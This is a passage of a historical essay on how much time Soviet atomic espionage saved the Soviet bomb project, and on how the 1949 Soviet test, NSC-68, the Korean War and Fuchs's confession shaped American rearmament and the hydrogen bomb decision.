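The choice of baseline matters even more. According to Shamberg, most Soviet scientists before the war thought any practical use of atomic energy was at least 15 to 20 years away. Someone who credits the spies with changing their minds could claim that espionage saved a decade. But A. M. Petrosyants, who worked on the project and later ran the Soviet atomic energy committee, wrote in 1995 that the Soviet army could have had nuclear weapons within a couple of years if Germany had not invaded. If that were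 true, the Soviets would hardly have needed the spies. Shamberg rejects the claim as patriotic and far from reality, and the Soviet shortage of uranium supports him.

A fair estimate of the time saved compares what happened with what would have happened without the spies. Stalin would still have learned from the bombing of Hiroshima that atomic bombs worked, and the US Army would still have published the Smyth Report, which outlined the American methods. So a stolen document that described only the general method gave the Soviets at most a head start until August 1945, and they had too little uranium to make much use of it.

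American forecasts are also a poor baseline for estimating how much time espionage saved. The CIA had expected the first Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953, so crediting the spies with the whole gap between the forecast and the 1949 test gives a saving of up to four years. But the forecasters may have misjudged Soviet industry, and a 1949 test would have surprised them just as much if Kurchatov had had no help from spies.

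### An illustrative calculation

The estimates also depend on which part of the project would have finished last. The numbers in this example are invented, though they are roughly on the scale of the Soviet project. They count months from Stalin's decree of August 1945. A plutonium bomb needs both a finished design and enough plutonium, so the earliest possible test date is the later of the two:

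test date = max(design ready, plutonium ready)

| What the spies provide | Design ready | Plutonium ready | First test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bomb design and reactor advice | 40 | 46 | 46 |
| Reactor advice only, with fast designers | 44 | 46 | 46 |
| Reactor advice only, with slow designers | 58 | 46 | 58 |
| Bomb design only | 40 | 64 | 64 |
| Nothing, with slow designers | 58 | 64 | 64 |

Suppose first that the reactor goes to plan and the plutonium is ready in month 46. If the designers are fast, they finish in month 44 without any help. A stolen design lets them finish four months earlier, but the test date doesn't change because they still have to wait for the plutonium. If the designers are slow, they finish in month 58 without help. The stolen design then saves them 18 months of work but brings the test forward by only 12, because they spend the other six waiting for plutonium.

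Now suppose that, without reactor advice, the engineers first try to build a heavy-water reactor. They cannot get enough heavy water, so they switch to graphite and lose 18 months, and the plutonium is not ready until month 64. The stolen bomb design alone then saves no time, even with slow designers, because the test still has to wait for the plutonium. Reactor advice alone saves six months, because the plutonium is then ready before the design. Together they save 18 months, three times the sum of their separate effects.

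This is one reason there's no single answer to how much time Fuchs's drawings saved. If the designers are slow, the drawings save 12 months when the reactor goes well and nothing when it goes badly. Historians may disagree about the drawings because they make different assumptions about the reactor.

The example assumes that the first test works. If a new Soviet design had a one in four chance of failing, and the plutonium for another attempt took eight months to make, the risk would delay the expected date of the first successful test by two months. A proven American design removed much of this risk, even if it did not make the designers any faster.

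### The case for a small saving

The best argument that espionage saved little time is that the first Soviet test had to wait for plutonium. Uranium shortages and a leaking reactor kept Kurchatov from having any plutonium metal until mid-1949, and the spies could do little about either problem. If Khariton's laboratory could have designed a working implosion bomb by then without help, the stolen drawings reduced its work but did not bring the test forward.

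The laboratory's schedule suggests that it could not. In a decree of June 1946, which Shamberg describes, the government ordered the laboratory to design the bomb's main parts by July 1947 and build experimental models by September. The laboratory missed these dates even though it had the American drawings. In February 1948 the government accepted that the work was new and had run into unforeseen difficulties, and moved the deadline to 1 March 1949. The designers did not settle the mass of the plutonium charge until July 1948, and they solved the last design problems in January 1949. They then tested the bomb's components until August.

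With the American drawings, the designers finished only about half a year before the first plutonium metal was ready. If the component tests of 1949 were essential, the designers had no time to spare. Either way, a year's delay in the design would have set the bomb back by at least several months.

It seems unlikely that the designers could have finished a year sooner and chose not to, though they may have worked more slowly because they knew the plutonium was late. Their deadlines came from Stalin's government, they had already missed one set, and they had reason to fear the consequences of missing another.

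### How long the designers would have needed alone

The Soviets' own bomb design gives a rough idea of how long they would have needed without the drawings. According to Shamberg, experimental work on it began in spring 1948, and the test followed in September 1951, about 41 months later. If the laboratories at Sarov had started on their own design when they opened in spring 1947 and taken the same time, they would have tested it around September 1950, a year after the actual first Soviet test.

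This matches the one-year estimate in the Russian publications, but the match may be partly luck. The designers could have gone faster if they had not been short of plutonium and busy with the copy for much of those 41 months. But they had already learned from the stolen material how implosion worked, and without it they would have started further back.

They would also have lacked Fuchs's warning that reactor-made plutonium gives off too many neutrons for a gun-type bomb. Suppose they had worked on a plutonium gun and discovered the problem only when the production reactor started in June 1948. In reality, Sarov solved the last design problems about 21 months after opening its laboratories, and tested the bomb seven months after that. If Sarov had turned to implosion in June 1948 and kept the same pace, it would have solved those problems in March 1950 and tested the bomb that October, 14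 months later than it did.

Assuming the same pace is optimistic, because the laboratory would not have had the drawings. But the discovery may also have come earlier than June 1948. If measurements on plutonium from the experimental reactor had revealed the problem in 1947, the wrong turn would have caused a much shorter delay. Both calculations are rough, but they make it more plausible that the bomb design and the plutonium warning saved about a year than that they saved almost no time.

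### The case for a large saving

People who think the spies saved several years usually argue, as Haynes does, that they kept the Soviets out of the Americans' dead ends. The plutonium gun was one dead end that the Soviets did avoid thanks to the spies. But the intelligence did not let Stalin's government choose one route and save the cost of the rest. In December 1945 the government set up a separate laboratory for heavy-water reactors and two design bureaus in Leningrad to develop equipment for enriching uranium by diffusion and by electromagnets. Some duplication was sensible when nobody in Moscow was sure which method would work with Soviet equipment. By then the Soviets could also read about the successful American methods in the Smyth Report.

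Another argument for a large saving, that the intelligence gave the Soviets the confidence to commit to a bomb, does not hold for Stalin and Beria. They had plenty of intelligence and still kept the project small until Hiroshima.

The argument works better for the bomb design after 1945. Shamberg writes that Stalin and his aides did not trust Soviet scientists to create an original bomb and wanted them to use the American design. Without the American design, Khariton would have had to persuade Beria to risk the first plutonium on an untested idea. Beria might have demanded more experiments or a rival design, either of which would have taken time. Nobody can measure how much time this saved, but it could easily have been a few months.

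The wartime intelligence may also have given Kurchatov's laboratory a head start. By August 1945 he had spent two years thinking about reactors, partly on the basis of stolen reports. Without those reports, his staff might have started later, after learning the basics from the Smyth Report. But the experimental reactor needed tens of tons of uranium to run, and the first large supply came from Germany in 1945, so some of the delay would have overlapped with the wait for uranium metal.

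The largest estimates are hard to defend because the Soviet Union was also enriching uranium. It had highly enriched uranium in 1951 and could still have built a gun-type bomb if Khariton had failed to make implosion work. A gun-type bomb needs several times as much uranium as an implosion bomb, so the Soviet Union might not have had enough until 1952 or later.

Spies also helped with this backup route by supplying plans of the Oak Ridge diffusion plant, so enriched uranium might have come later without those plans. But the plans did not prevent the breakdowns that delayed the Soviet plant. Espionage saved three years or more only if both the plutonium and the uranium work would have gone badly without it, which is possible but unlikely.

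### Checking the estimates against Britain

Britain took almost seven years from approving its plutonium plant to its first test. The Soviet Union had less complete information than Britain but took four years from Stalin's decree to its first test, so the stolen information cannot explain why the Soviet project was faster.

The British record also suggests that four years is too high an estimate of the time saved. Without espionage, the first Soviet test would then have come in 1953, eight years after the crash programme began and about ten months after the British test. A project with hundreds of thousands of workers and first claim on Soviet industry would have taken a year longer than a much smaller British one. That is possible, because designing an implosion bomb from nothing was hard.

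The comparison with Britain is weaker as a check on smaller estimates of the time saved, because the most important unknown is how long Khariton's group would have needed without the American design, and Britain never had to work without it. British engineers also had American advice about graphite and a share of the Congolese uranium. In Britain, as in the Soviet Union, the plutonium arrived only shortly before the test. This confirms that production usually determines the timing in a country that already has the design, but it doesn't show what would have happened without one.

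### The range the evidence supports

The evidence best supports an estimate that Soviet atomic espionage as a whole saved one to two years, compared with a program that had no spies but still knew about Hiroshima and the Smyth Report. About one year of that probably came from the bomb design and the warning about plutonium. The rest would have come from help with reactors and uranium, where the evidence is thinner, and from the lower risk of a failed test. A saving of less than six months is possible if Khariton's group could have designed an implosion bomb almost as quickly by itself, but the group's missed deadlines make that doubtful.

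Saving even one year could have mattered. Haynes argues that the bomb was one of the reasons Stalin gave North Korea for approving its attack on the South, which came in June 1950, ten months after the Soviet test. Had the test come a year later, Stalin would have had to make that decision without a bomb. Haynes also suggests that the world would have been safer if the Soviet Union had not got the bomb until after Stalin. A delay of one to two years would have been too short for that, because Stalin lived until March 1953 and would still have had the bomb for at least a year and a half.

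Historians could narrow the range with more Soviet technical records. The most useful would be the production reactor's monthly plutonium output and the dates of the successful explosive tests at Sarov. These would show whether the design was finished before the plutonium was ready, and if so, how long before. Kurchatov's dated notes on each batch of intelligence would also help, especially where historians can match them to a change in the reactor or the bomb. Russia has released many documents since Holloway finished his book. He said in 2018 that they would change some things in it but not the fundamental story.

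The spies' own files would probably change the estimate less. Koval's reports might still contain something useful about polonium. In 2019, according to The Moscow Times, Klehr and Haynes were awaiting American files on Seborer. Those files could show what he knew about the firing circuit, but not whether the information reached the Soviet designers. According to Shamberg, the designers had intelligence on the bomb's nuclear charge but none on how to detonate it. If that is right, either Seborer never passed on the circuit or it never reached them.

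Some spies may also remain unidentified. The Federation of American Scientists cites a claim from KGB sources that ten agents of Fuchs's calibre had worked in the West, six of them in the United States. One was supposedly an American physicist code-named Perseus, though Wellerstein notes that Perseus may have been a hoax or a mistranslation. If Perseus existed but only sent Moscow what Fuchs and Hall had already provided, he would have saved the Soviets little additional time. He would matter more if he had worked on the reactors at Hanford, because plutonium production is where the Soviets most needed help and where there is least evidence that they got it.

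## The first Soviet test and the American build-up

Espionage sped up the Soviet bomb project, and the first test came in August 1949, while American officials were cutting the defence budget. Most of their forecasts had put the test in the 1950s. They did not rearm on a large scale until North Korea invaded the South ten months later. Historians therefore have to separate the effects of the test from those of the war to judge what the spies contributed to the arms race.

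### American forecasts

Gordin has collected the forecasts that Americans made during the monopoly. In September 1945 Groves told the War Department that the Soviets would need three years to learn the science and five to solve the industrial problems if they made a major effort, or seven to ten years at a normal peacetime pace. In October he told a House committee that another country would need five to twenty years. In November he told the Senate that the Soviets would need fifteen to twenty years if they worked in complete secrecy, and probably closer to twenty.

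Some physicists expected a bomb sooner. Leo Szilard, who had worked on the American project, predicted in October 1945 that it would take six years. Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz estimated five in a 1946 article, after considering the motives, scientists, industry and uranium that a country would need. Both forecasts pointed to 1951. But Oppenheimer wrote in April 1948 that the Soviet Union would not have a bomb "for a long time to come". Arthur Compton, who had run the project's Chicago laboratory, said the same year that it would take at least four more years and that he wouldn't be surprised if it took until 1970.

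In July 1948, the CIA's director sent Truman his own forecast, *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*. He wrote that it was "remotely possible" that the Soviets would have a bomb by mid-1950, but that the most probable date was mid-1953. He admitted that the CIA could not tell how far the Soviet project had progressed, and that it had based the dates on American, British and Canadian experience.

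Gordin finds that people with more access to secrets tended to predict later dates for the first Soviet bomb, and so were further from the truth. In his account, Groves expected a long delay because he knew, as most other forecasters did not, that he had bought up nearly all the known uranium, and because as an engineer he thought the factories were the hard part. The physicists thought mainly about the physics, which they knew their Soviet colleagues could manage. Gordin doesn't give the physicists much credit for being closer, since the obstacles Groves foresaw did slow the Soviets down, though less than he expected.

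This pattern has exceptions. Bethe, who had led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, knew the bomb's design as well as anyone, and his forecast was off by only about two years. Groves's first forecast was also fairly good if he meant that the scientific and industrial work would overlap, since five years of major effort would then have produced a bomb in 1950. The kind of secrets a forecaster knew seems to have mattered more than how many he knew.

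The fact that many forecasters said "five years" is also less impressive than it looks. They rarely said whether they meant a working reactor, a first test or a stockpile, and according to Gordin, people who said five years in 1945 were still saying it in 1947 and 1949. The armed services had their own interests too. The Air Force, which would carry American atomic bombs, expected a Soviet bomb soon, while the Navy expected it late.

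None of these forecasts explicitly allowed for espionage. Groves knew more about it than the other forecasters but seems not to have considered it. The forecasters of 1948 left it out even though newspapers had reported on the Canadian spy ring two years earlier. If espionage saved one to two years, a Soviet Union without spies would have tested its first bomb between August 1950 and August 1951, which is close to what Szilard, Bethe and Seitz expected. The CIA's most probable date was almost four years late, so spying can account for about half of that error at most, and the rest came from underestimating what Stalin's government could do.

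### What the United States did with its monopoly

The United States first planned to give up its nuclear monopoly under conditions it set. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, written by officials and advisers in 1946, argued that the monopoly would "inevitably disappear" and that international control would only speed this up. Truman sent the financier Bernard Baruch to present a version of the report's plan at the United Nations that June. Under the plan, an international authority would own or control the world's atomic resources, and no country could veto punishment for violations. The United States would keep its bombs until the system was working. The Soviet delegates wanted the Americans to destroy their bombs first and objected to the inspections, and the talks deadlocked.

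Holloway told the Atomic Heritage Foundation that Washington and Moscow held no substantive talks about the bomb in the ten months between Hiroshima and Baruch's proposal. When he began his research, he agreed with Niels Bohr that an early approach to Stalin might have led to cooperation. He came to think that Stalin would have wanted his own bomb anyway, although more candour from Truman at Potsdam might have improved relations somewhat. If he is right, better terms in the Baruch Plan would not have stopped the Soviet project.

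The opposite policy was preventive war, an attack on the Soviet Union before it could build a bomb or a large stockpile. Some Americans favoured it, but Truman never adopted it. In April 1950, after the monopoly had ended, a group of his officials formally considered and rejected it because it was morally repugnant and the United States could not win quickly. That August the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, suggested in a speech that the country might start a war to compel peace, and the administration disowned him.

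Stalin does not seem to have expected an attack either. According to Holloway, he saw the Americans demobilising and thought the next great war was 20 or 30 years away. Until he had a bomb, his policy was to show that the American one did not frighten him. This was partly bluff, but the Americans had much less to threaten him with than most people realised. In early 1947 they probably had the parts for seven bombs and had not assembled any of them. Only 23 of the aircraft the Air Force had modified to carry them were still working.

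The US government kept these early figures secret until December 1993, according to the NNSA, the agency responsible for American warheads. Outside researchers Norris, Cochran and Arkin had estimated the stockpile at 700 by 1950, almost twice the real number. The totals below come from NRDC's *Table of US Nuclear Warheads*. Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons* gives the same totals up to 1950.

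| End of year | American warheads | Increase during the year |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 6 | |
| 1946 | 11 | 5 |
| 1947 | 32 | 21 |
| 1948 | 110 | 78 |
| 1949 | 235 | 125 |
| 1950 | 369 | 134 |
| 1951 | 640 | 271 |
| 1952 | 1,005 | 365 |
| 1953 | 1,436 | 431 |

The American stockpile more than tripled in 1948 and doubled in 1949, mostly before anyone in Washington knew of a Soviet bomb. In 1950, the first full year after the test, the Americans added only nine more warheads than they had added in 1949. New plants take years to build, so the warheads added in 1950 came mainly from earlier decisions.

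### The expansion before August 1949

One of those decisions followed a series of tests in the Pacific in spring 1948, code-named Sandstone. The tests allowed the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that had taken over from Groves, to get more bombs out of its scarce material and make them on something like an assembly line. After that year's Berlin crisis, the commission decided to add a third gaseous diffusion plant at Oak Ridge. In May 1949 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, concluded that they needed far more bombs than all these plants could supply. To meet their request, the commission would have to build a fourth diffusion plant and redesign a new reactor at Hanford.

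Truman was not convinced. In *President Truman to the Executive Secretary of the National Security Council (Souers)*, a letter of July 1949, he put the cost of the new plants at $300 million or more, plus about $60 million a year to run them. The military wanted to reach its new targets by January 1956. Truman appointed Acheson, Defense Secretary Louis Johnson and the commission's chairman, David Lilienthal, to advise him on whether the country needed the expansion. He also asked how such a visible acceleration would affect relations with other countries, and whether he could pay for it by cutting other parts of the defence budget.

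By the time the Soviet bomb exploded a month later, the military had asked for the next large expansion, but Truman had not agreed to it.

### Detection and the first response

On 3 September 1949, an American WB-29 aircraft flying off the Kamchatka peninsula collected radioactive dust, according to *Making the H-Bomb* in Air & Space Forces Magazine. After more flights, a panel of scientists led by Vannevar Bush and including Oppenheimer concluded that the dust came from an atomic explosion in the Soviet Union in late August. Truman announced this on 23 September at the urging of the Joint Chiefs.

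The announcement astonished the Soviets, who had kept quiet about the test. Gordin thinks they feared an American attack before they had built up a stockpile. Soviet secrecy might have worked if the United States had not been watching for a test. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's *Security and Intelligence* (1951) gave much of the credit for detecting the first two Soviet tests to a handful of people, most of them committee members, which is a self-serving claim. But without the air samples, American officials would probably have kept planning for the first Soviet bomb to arrive in the 1950s, and the test would not have affected their decisions until they found out about it some other way.

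The day after the announcement, Lilienthal said that the United States must do everything necessary to secure "unquestioned leadership" in atomic arms. He added that it had already greatly increased production, according to the newspaper report *U.S. Steps Up Production of Atom Bombs*. In October, General Omar Bradley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, admitted that the Soviets had beaten the military's earliest estimate by several months. He also said that the country's defence plans were well under way and that it should review its spending, the New Zealand Press Association reported in *Soviet Atomic Explosion Will Influence Defence Plans In United States*.

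Truman approved the military's expansion of bomb production that October. The test clearly made this easier, but he might have approved some version of the plan without it, since the Joint Chiefs had already made their case and bombs were cheaper than divisions. The Atomic Energy Commission's General Advisory Committee, a panel of scientists chaired by Oppenheimer, also called for more fissile material in *General Advisory Committee's Majority and Minority Reports on Building the H-Bomb* (1949), the report in which it advised against a hydrogen bomb.

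*Atomic Shield*, the commission's official history (Hewlett and Duncan, 1972), describes a "clean break" in the summer of 1949, around the time of the Soviet test, after which military needs increasingly overshadowed the early hopes for peaceful atomic energy. This is a fair description of the mood, but by the book's own account the new weapon requirements of 1949 came before the test, and the next set of production goals came only after the Korean War had begun.

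### NSC-68 and the budget that did not move

The most famous American response was a policy paper called NSC-68. The official history by the Joint Chiefs of Staff traces it to two shocks, the Soviet test and the Communist victory in China. On 31 January 1950, the day he announced work on the hydrogen bomb, Truman ordered the State and Defense Departments to reassess American policy in light of the Soviet bomb. Paul Nitze, who ran the State Department's planning staff, led the group that wrote the paper.

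Nitze's group used a CIA estimate that the Soviet Union could have 200 atomic bombs by mid-1954, enough for "devastating attacks" on parts of North America. Less than two years earlier, the CIA had expected at most 50 Soviet bombs in 1955. The test had therefore changed American expectations of the Soviet stockpile as well as of the first bomb. The group rejected carrying on as before, withdrawing to the Western Hemisphere and waging preventive war, and instead recommended a rapid military build-up with allies. The paper gave no cost for this, but the group's members privately thought the military budget should rise from $13 billion to $35 billion or even $50 billion.

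The Vandenberg Coalition (2026), an American foreign policy group, writes that the Soviet test influenced NSC-68 and that the paper reoriented American strategy for a generation. Both points are reasonable, but NSC-68 achieved little at first. In January 1950, less than four months after announcing the Soviet test, Truman had asked Congress for about $13 billion for defence, nearly 10% less than the year before. In March, Johnson set a slightly lower ceiling for the following year's budget. When Nitze tried to brief him on the draft later that month, Johnson banged his fist on the table, refused to hear the conclusions and ended the meeting after 14 minutes.

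Johnson eventually endorsed the paper, but Truman withheld his approval in April and asked what it would cost, saying that he would not "buy a pig in a poke". His budget officials attacked the paper because they thought Nitze's group had exaggerated Soviet military strength and ignored the poverty and injustice that won the communists support in other countries.

There were signs that Truman was softening. Johnson reportedly told colleagues in April that his economy programme was dead, and on 26 April he asked Congress for another $350 million. He listed the Soviet bomb first among his reasons, then China, South-East Asia and several smaller incidents. But the request was less than 3% of the budget, and on 4 May Truman told reporters that next year's defence budget would be smaller still and that "we are not alarmed in any sense of the word".

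Even the military was planning for a much smaller build-up than Nitze had in mind. In June, Admiral Forrest Sherman, the head of the Navy, thought his colleagues' force goals for 1954 were unrealistically high and proposed his own, which would cost $15.3 billion.

### What the Korean War changed

North Korea invaded the South on 25 June 1950, and by the end of the month Truman had sent American forces to fight. He asked Congress for an extra $10.5 billion in July, $1.2 billion in August and $16.8 billion in December. The change is easy to see in the official figures:

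| Date | Budget figure | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|---|
| January 1950 | Truman's defence request for fiscal year 1951 | 13.1 |
| March 1950 | Johnson's ceiling for the three services, fiscal year 1952 | 12.2 |
| June 1950 | Senate subcommittee's proposal for fiscal year 1951 | 15.6 |
| January 1951 | Total appropriated for fiscal year 1951 | 43.0 |

Spending rose more slowly than appropriations because factories needed time to make the weapons. Truman said in a message published by the Truman Library (1951) that he expected to spend $19.4 billion on defence in fiscal year 1951 and $39.5 billion in the next.

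Much of this money had little to do with fighting in Korea. Of the $4 billion in extra military aid that Truman requested for allies that summer, $3.5 billion was for Western Europe. The invasion had persuaded American leaders that Moscow would now use armies to expand, and they feared that Europe might be next. Chinese troops entered the war in late 1950. According to the Wilson Center's *Korea and the Fear of World War III*, officials spent the first months of 1951 drawing up budgets to carry out the NSC-68 programme in full, and they brought forward its completion date.

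The Soviet test therefore helped to produce the plan, but it was funded because of the war. Acheson, who had backed NSC-68 from the start, later doubted that the large expansion would have happened if the Russians had not been "stupid enough" to instigate the attack on South Korea. His view carries weight because he had good reason to exaggerate the paper's influence. The Council on Foreign Relations' *TWE Remembers NSC-68* also describes the paper's fate as in doubt before the war because of its cost.

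Without NSC-68, American rearmament would probably have been smaller and less organised, but still far larger than anything Truman had accepted in May. One could argue that the test mattered more than this, because without the paper Truman might have treated Korea as a local war and paid only for the troops he sent there. Nitze's group had given his officials a reason to see the invasion as part of a worldwide Soviet plan, and a programme that was ready to use. But most of them already believed in the Soviet threat, and the Chinese intervention would have frightened them in any case.

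Some spending did follow directly from the Soviet bomb, since the United States had little need to protect its cities from atomic attack while no other country had atomic weapons. The day after Truman announced the test, General George Kenney called for round-the-clock radar and fighter defences. In May 1950, before the Korean War, civil defence planners proposed a programme that would cost $470 million in 1951 and $3.6 billion a year by 1954, because they expected that the Soviets could by then attack important American targets.

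The effect on the Air Force's bombers is less clear. Its secretary, Stuart Symington, said the Soviet bomb was a revolutionary factor that required higher spending, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. But he already thought before the test that the Air Force needed 70 groups of aircraft instead of the 48 it had. The test strengthened his argument, but he didn't get the money until the Korean War.

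### Whether the Soviet bomb encouraged Stalin in Korea

The Korean War was the main reason the United States funded its rearmament, so the spies may have influenced the build-up mainly by influencing Stalin. If the Soviet bomb persuaded him to approve the invasion of South Korea, espionage helped bring on the war and the rearmament that followed.

Stalin's approval of the North Korean attack is well documented. *Soviet Files Show Stalin's OK Led to Korean War* (Roanoke Times, 1993) reported that Holloway and Kathryn Weathersby, another American historian, said they had found proof of it in newly opened Soviet archives. Stalin also had a real choice. Kraus, a historian at the Wilson Center in Washington, thinks that Kim Il Sung, the North Korean leader, would never have dared to attack without approval from Stalin or Mao, and probably not without Soviet arms, advisers and money.

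Kim had asked for permission to invade South Korea dozens of times since the autumn of 1948. Stalin had refused, mainly because he feared that the United States would intervene, but he agreed in the first months of 1950. Weathersby told American RadioWorks that Stalin thought the Americans were unlikely to fight for Korea because they had not fought to save China, and that intelligence from the United States seemed to confirm this. By her account, he also thought the Soviet atomic bomb made them even less likely to intervene.

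This is good evidence that Stalin thought the bomb was relevant, but not that it changed his mind. He was still turning Kim down at the end of December 1949, four months after the test. Mao had proclaimed the People's Republic since the test, and in January 1950 Acheson gave a speech that left South Korea outside the line the United States promised to defend. Stalin may also have mentioned the bomb to reassure Kim. Some historians think he cared more about his position in China than about Korea. A letter discussed in Wilson Center's *Did Stalin Lure the United States into the Korean War?* implies that he hoped to use a Chinese intervention to shift the balance of power in his favour. If that was his aim from the start, he had less reason to want the bomb to deter the Americans from intervening.

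Stalin had also taken large risks before he had a bomb, such as blockading West Berlin in 1948. But a blockade is easier to call off than an invasion, so Berlin does not prove that he would have approved the Korean attack without a bomb. In spring 1950 he had few or no usable bombs. That matters less than it seems, because deterrence depended on the Americans' estimate of his arsenal, and Nitze's group believed that the Soviets could already launch atomic attacks on selected targets in North America.

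The bomb probably made Stalin's decision easier but influenced it less than the Communist victory in China and the apparent lack of American interest in Korea. He more likely than not would have approved the invasion of South Korea in 1950 without the bomb. The evidence does not allow much confidence, however, because he had refused for so long and something small might have changed his mind.

### If the first test had come in 1951 or 1952

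Holloway thought that Soviet scientists working without espionage would probably have tested their first bomb in 1951 or 1952. The effect of this delay on the United States would have depended largely on whether Stalin still approved the invasion of South Korea.

If he did, American rearmament would have begun in the summer of 1950, much as it really did. The government might have reviewed its strategy because of China, but it would not have had an estimate that the Soviet Union would have 200 bombs by 1954, and its plans for Europe might have been less ambitious. The Soviet test would have come when defence spending was already rising towards $40 billion a year. By August 1951 the United States would have had around 500 warheads, compared with fewer than 235 at the time of the real test. A Soviet bomb would still have alarmed Americans, but their government would already have been doing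 most of what it did in response to both events.

If Stalin had waited for his own bomb before letting Kim attack, the difference would have been much larger. Truman planned to hold defence spending at about $13 billion, and without a war he would probably have come close. Between September 1949 and June 1950, the real test led to more bomb production and an ambitious plan that Truman did not want to pay for. A first test in 1951 might then have had the same effect, and the large build-up would have needed some other crisis.

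The timing of some decisions would have been the same in either case. The Americans had already improved their production methods, planned a third diffusion plant and founded NATO before August 1949. Truman might have taken longer to approve the fourth diffusion plant, but he would have had little reason to refuse once the Korean War began. Air and civil defence programmes would have been delayed almost as long as the Soviet test, because they made no sense without a Soviet bomb. The hydrogen bomb is a separate case, since Truman made that decision before the war.

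This is more complicated if espionage saved the Soviet Union only one year. Without spying, the test would then have come in August 1950, when American troops were retreating in Korea and Truman had just asked Congress for billions of dollars. It might have frightened Washington more than it did in September 1949.

### The argument that ending the monopoly prevented war

Several of the spies later said they had wanted to make the world safer by ending the American monopoly. In a statement published in 1997, Hall suggested that without a Soviet bomb the United States might have dropped atomic bombs on China in 1949 or the early 1950s. He said that if he had helped to prevent this, he accepted the charge of having changed history. Greenglass testified that he had expected the two powers to "offset each other". Nunn May called his spying a contribution to the safety of mankind.

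The Federation of American Scientists notes that the political scientist Kenneth Waltz defended this idea in 1981, arguing that nuclear weapons can stabilise relations between rivals by making war too dangerous for both. But the federation is unconvinced by the spies' version of the argument. It says the West, as it turned out, was not inclined to exploit its advantage through risky expansion, let alone preventive war.

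The American record before the test supports this reply. The United States had the only atomic bombs for four years and used none after Nagasaki, even during the Berlin blockade. This was partly because its stockpile was small. By 1951 it would have had several hundred bombs, so its restraint when it had a few dozen is only partial evidence of how it would have acted then.

Timing is another problem for Hall's defenders. The Soviet Union would have built a bomb without him, so the spies could have helped keep the peace only during the one or two years they saved the Soviet programme. The danger in those years was greatest in late 1950, when Chinese troops were driving the Americans back in Korea. On 30 November Truman told reporters that the use of atomic bombs was under active consideration. If the Soviet Union had still had no bomb, the United States would have had one less reason to hold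 back, but others would have remained, including alarmed allies, a shortage of good targets in Korea and the military's wish to keep its bombs for a war with the Soviet Union.

The Korean War killed well over two million people, which weighs against this possible benefit. If the bomb made Stalin even slightly more willing to let Kim attack, Hall and Fuchs helped make that war more likely. The end of the American monopoly did not calm Stalin either. According to Holloway, he had thought a great war was decades away, but NSC-68 and the American build-up made him fear it might come as early as 1954, and he ordered a large expansion of the Eastern European armies.

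## The hydrogen bomb decisions in Washington and Moscow

President Truman announced on 31 January 1950 that the United States would work on a hydrogen bomb, four days after Klaus Fuchs signed his confession in London. Even so, the dates suggest that the decision probably wasn't a reaction to the spying, though Fuchs's case did influence a stronger order that Truman gave in March. Between the two orders, Stalin approved a Soviet hydrogen bomb in response to Truman's announcement.

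### The American debate

A hydrogen bomb gets part of its energy from fusion, in which light nuclei join together. The main fuel in the early designs was deuterium, a form of hydrogen with one neutron in its nucleus. Deuterium burns only at hundreds of millions of degrees, so the designers planned to ignite it with an atomic bomb. The hydrogen bomb was attractive because it could be made larger than an atomic bomb. Critical mass limits the practical size of an atomic bomb, but deuterium has no critical mass, so in principle a designer can keep adding more.

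Edward Teller, a physicist at Los Alamos, had pursued the hydrogen bomb since 1942, and the Soviet atomic test of August 1949 gave him a much stronger argument for it. On 30 October the Atomic Energy Commission's General Advisory Committee unanimously advised against building the bomb. Its report gave a determined effort a better than even chance of success within five years. But the scientists thought the bomb would mainly kill civilians, and that the United States could already respond to a Soviet hydrogen bomb with its atomic bombs. Six of them, including Oppenheimer, wanted the United States to set an example by renouncing the weapon. Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi preferred to ask other countries for a pledge not to build one, because the Americans could probably detect a test by any country that broke it.

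Lewis Strauss, one of the five atomic energy commissioners, wrote to Truman in November that it would be unwise to give up a weapon that an enemy could be expected to build. He did not believe moral arguments would restrain the Soviet government. Senator McMahon, who now chaired the congressional committee on atomic energy, warned Truman that year of catastrophe if the Soviets got the hydrogen bomb first. Teller wanted a publicly declared crash programme.

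The two sides in the American debate disagreed about whether American restraint could influence Stalin, and about how much it would matter if the Soviet Union had hydrogen bombs and the United States had only atomic ones. Neither side knew whether a hydrogen bomb would work. Truman asked Acheson, Johnson and Lilienthal to advise him. The three had also reviewed the expansion of bomb production.

The debate was supposed to be secret, but a senator mentioned the bomb on television in November. Wellerstein and Geist think the resulting publicity prompted Truman to act (*The secret of the Soviet hydrogen bomb*, 2017).

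### Who knew about Fuchs, and when

The main events took place within seven weeks:

- **24 January 1950:** Fuchs admits to William Skardon, an interrogator from the British Security Service, that he has been a spy.
- **27 January:** He dictates and signs a confession at the War Office in London.
- **30 January:** He tells Michael Perrin, the British atomic official, what technical information he gave the Soviets.
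- **31 January:** Truman decides to go ahead with the hydrogen bomb and announces it.
- **2 February:** British police arrest Fuchs, and the public learns of it the next day.
- **About 24 February:** Stalin signs two decrees on the hydrogen bomb.
- **10 March:** Truman orders preparations for producing the bomb.

The FBI had suspected Fuchs since the autumn of 1949, so a few people in Washington knew about the case during the debate. It is less clear who outside the FBI had heard of his confession by 31 January, and there is no good evidence that Truman had. Perrin took down the technical details only the day before the decision, which left almost no time for anyone in Washington to study what Fuchs had said about the hydrogen bomb.

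The bomb's main supporters had also committed themselves before Fuchs confessed. Strauss and McMahon wrote to Truman in November, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff sent their arguments for the bomb in mid-January. On 19 January, five days before Fuchs admitted anything, Truman told his aide Sidney Souers that the Joint Chiefs' paper made a lot of sense. If news of the confession reached him later that month, it probably confirmed a decision he was already close to making.

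### Whether Truman would have gone ahead anyway

Truman's meeting with his three advisers on 31 January lasted about seven minutes. Lilienthal started to explain his doubts, but Truman cut him short and asked whether the Russians could build the bomb. When the advisers said they could, Truman replied that the United States had no choice.

That reasoning required only a belief that the rival could build the weapon, not a spy scandal, and the test of August 1949 had already shown that Soviet scientists were highly capable. Congress, the military and most of the newspapers also supported building the hydrogen bomb. Truman would very probably have made the same decision even if Fuchs had never confessed.

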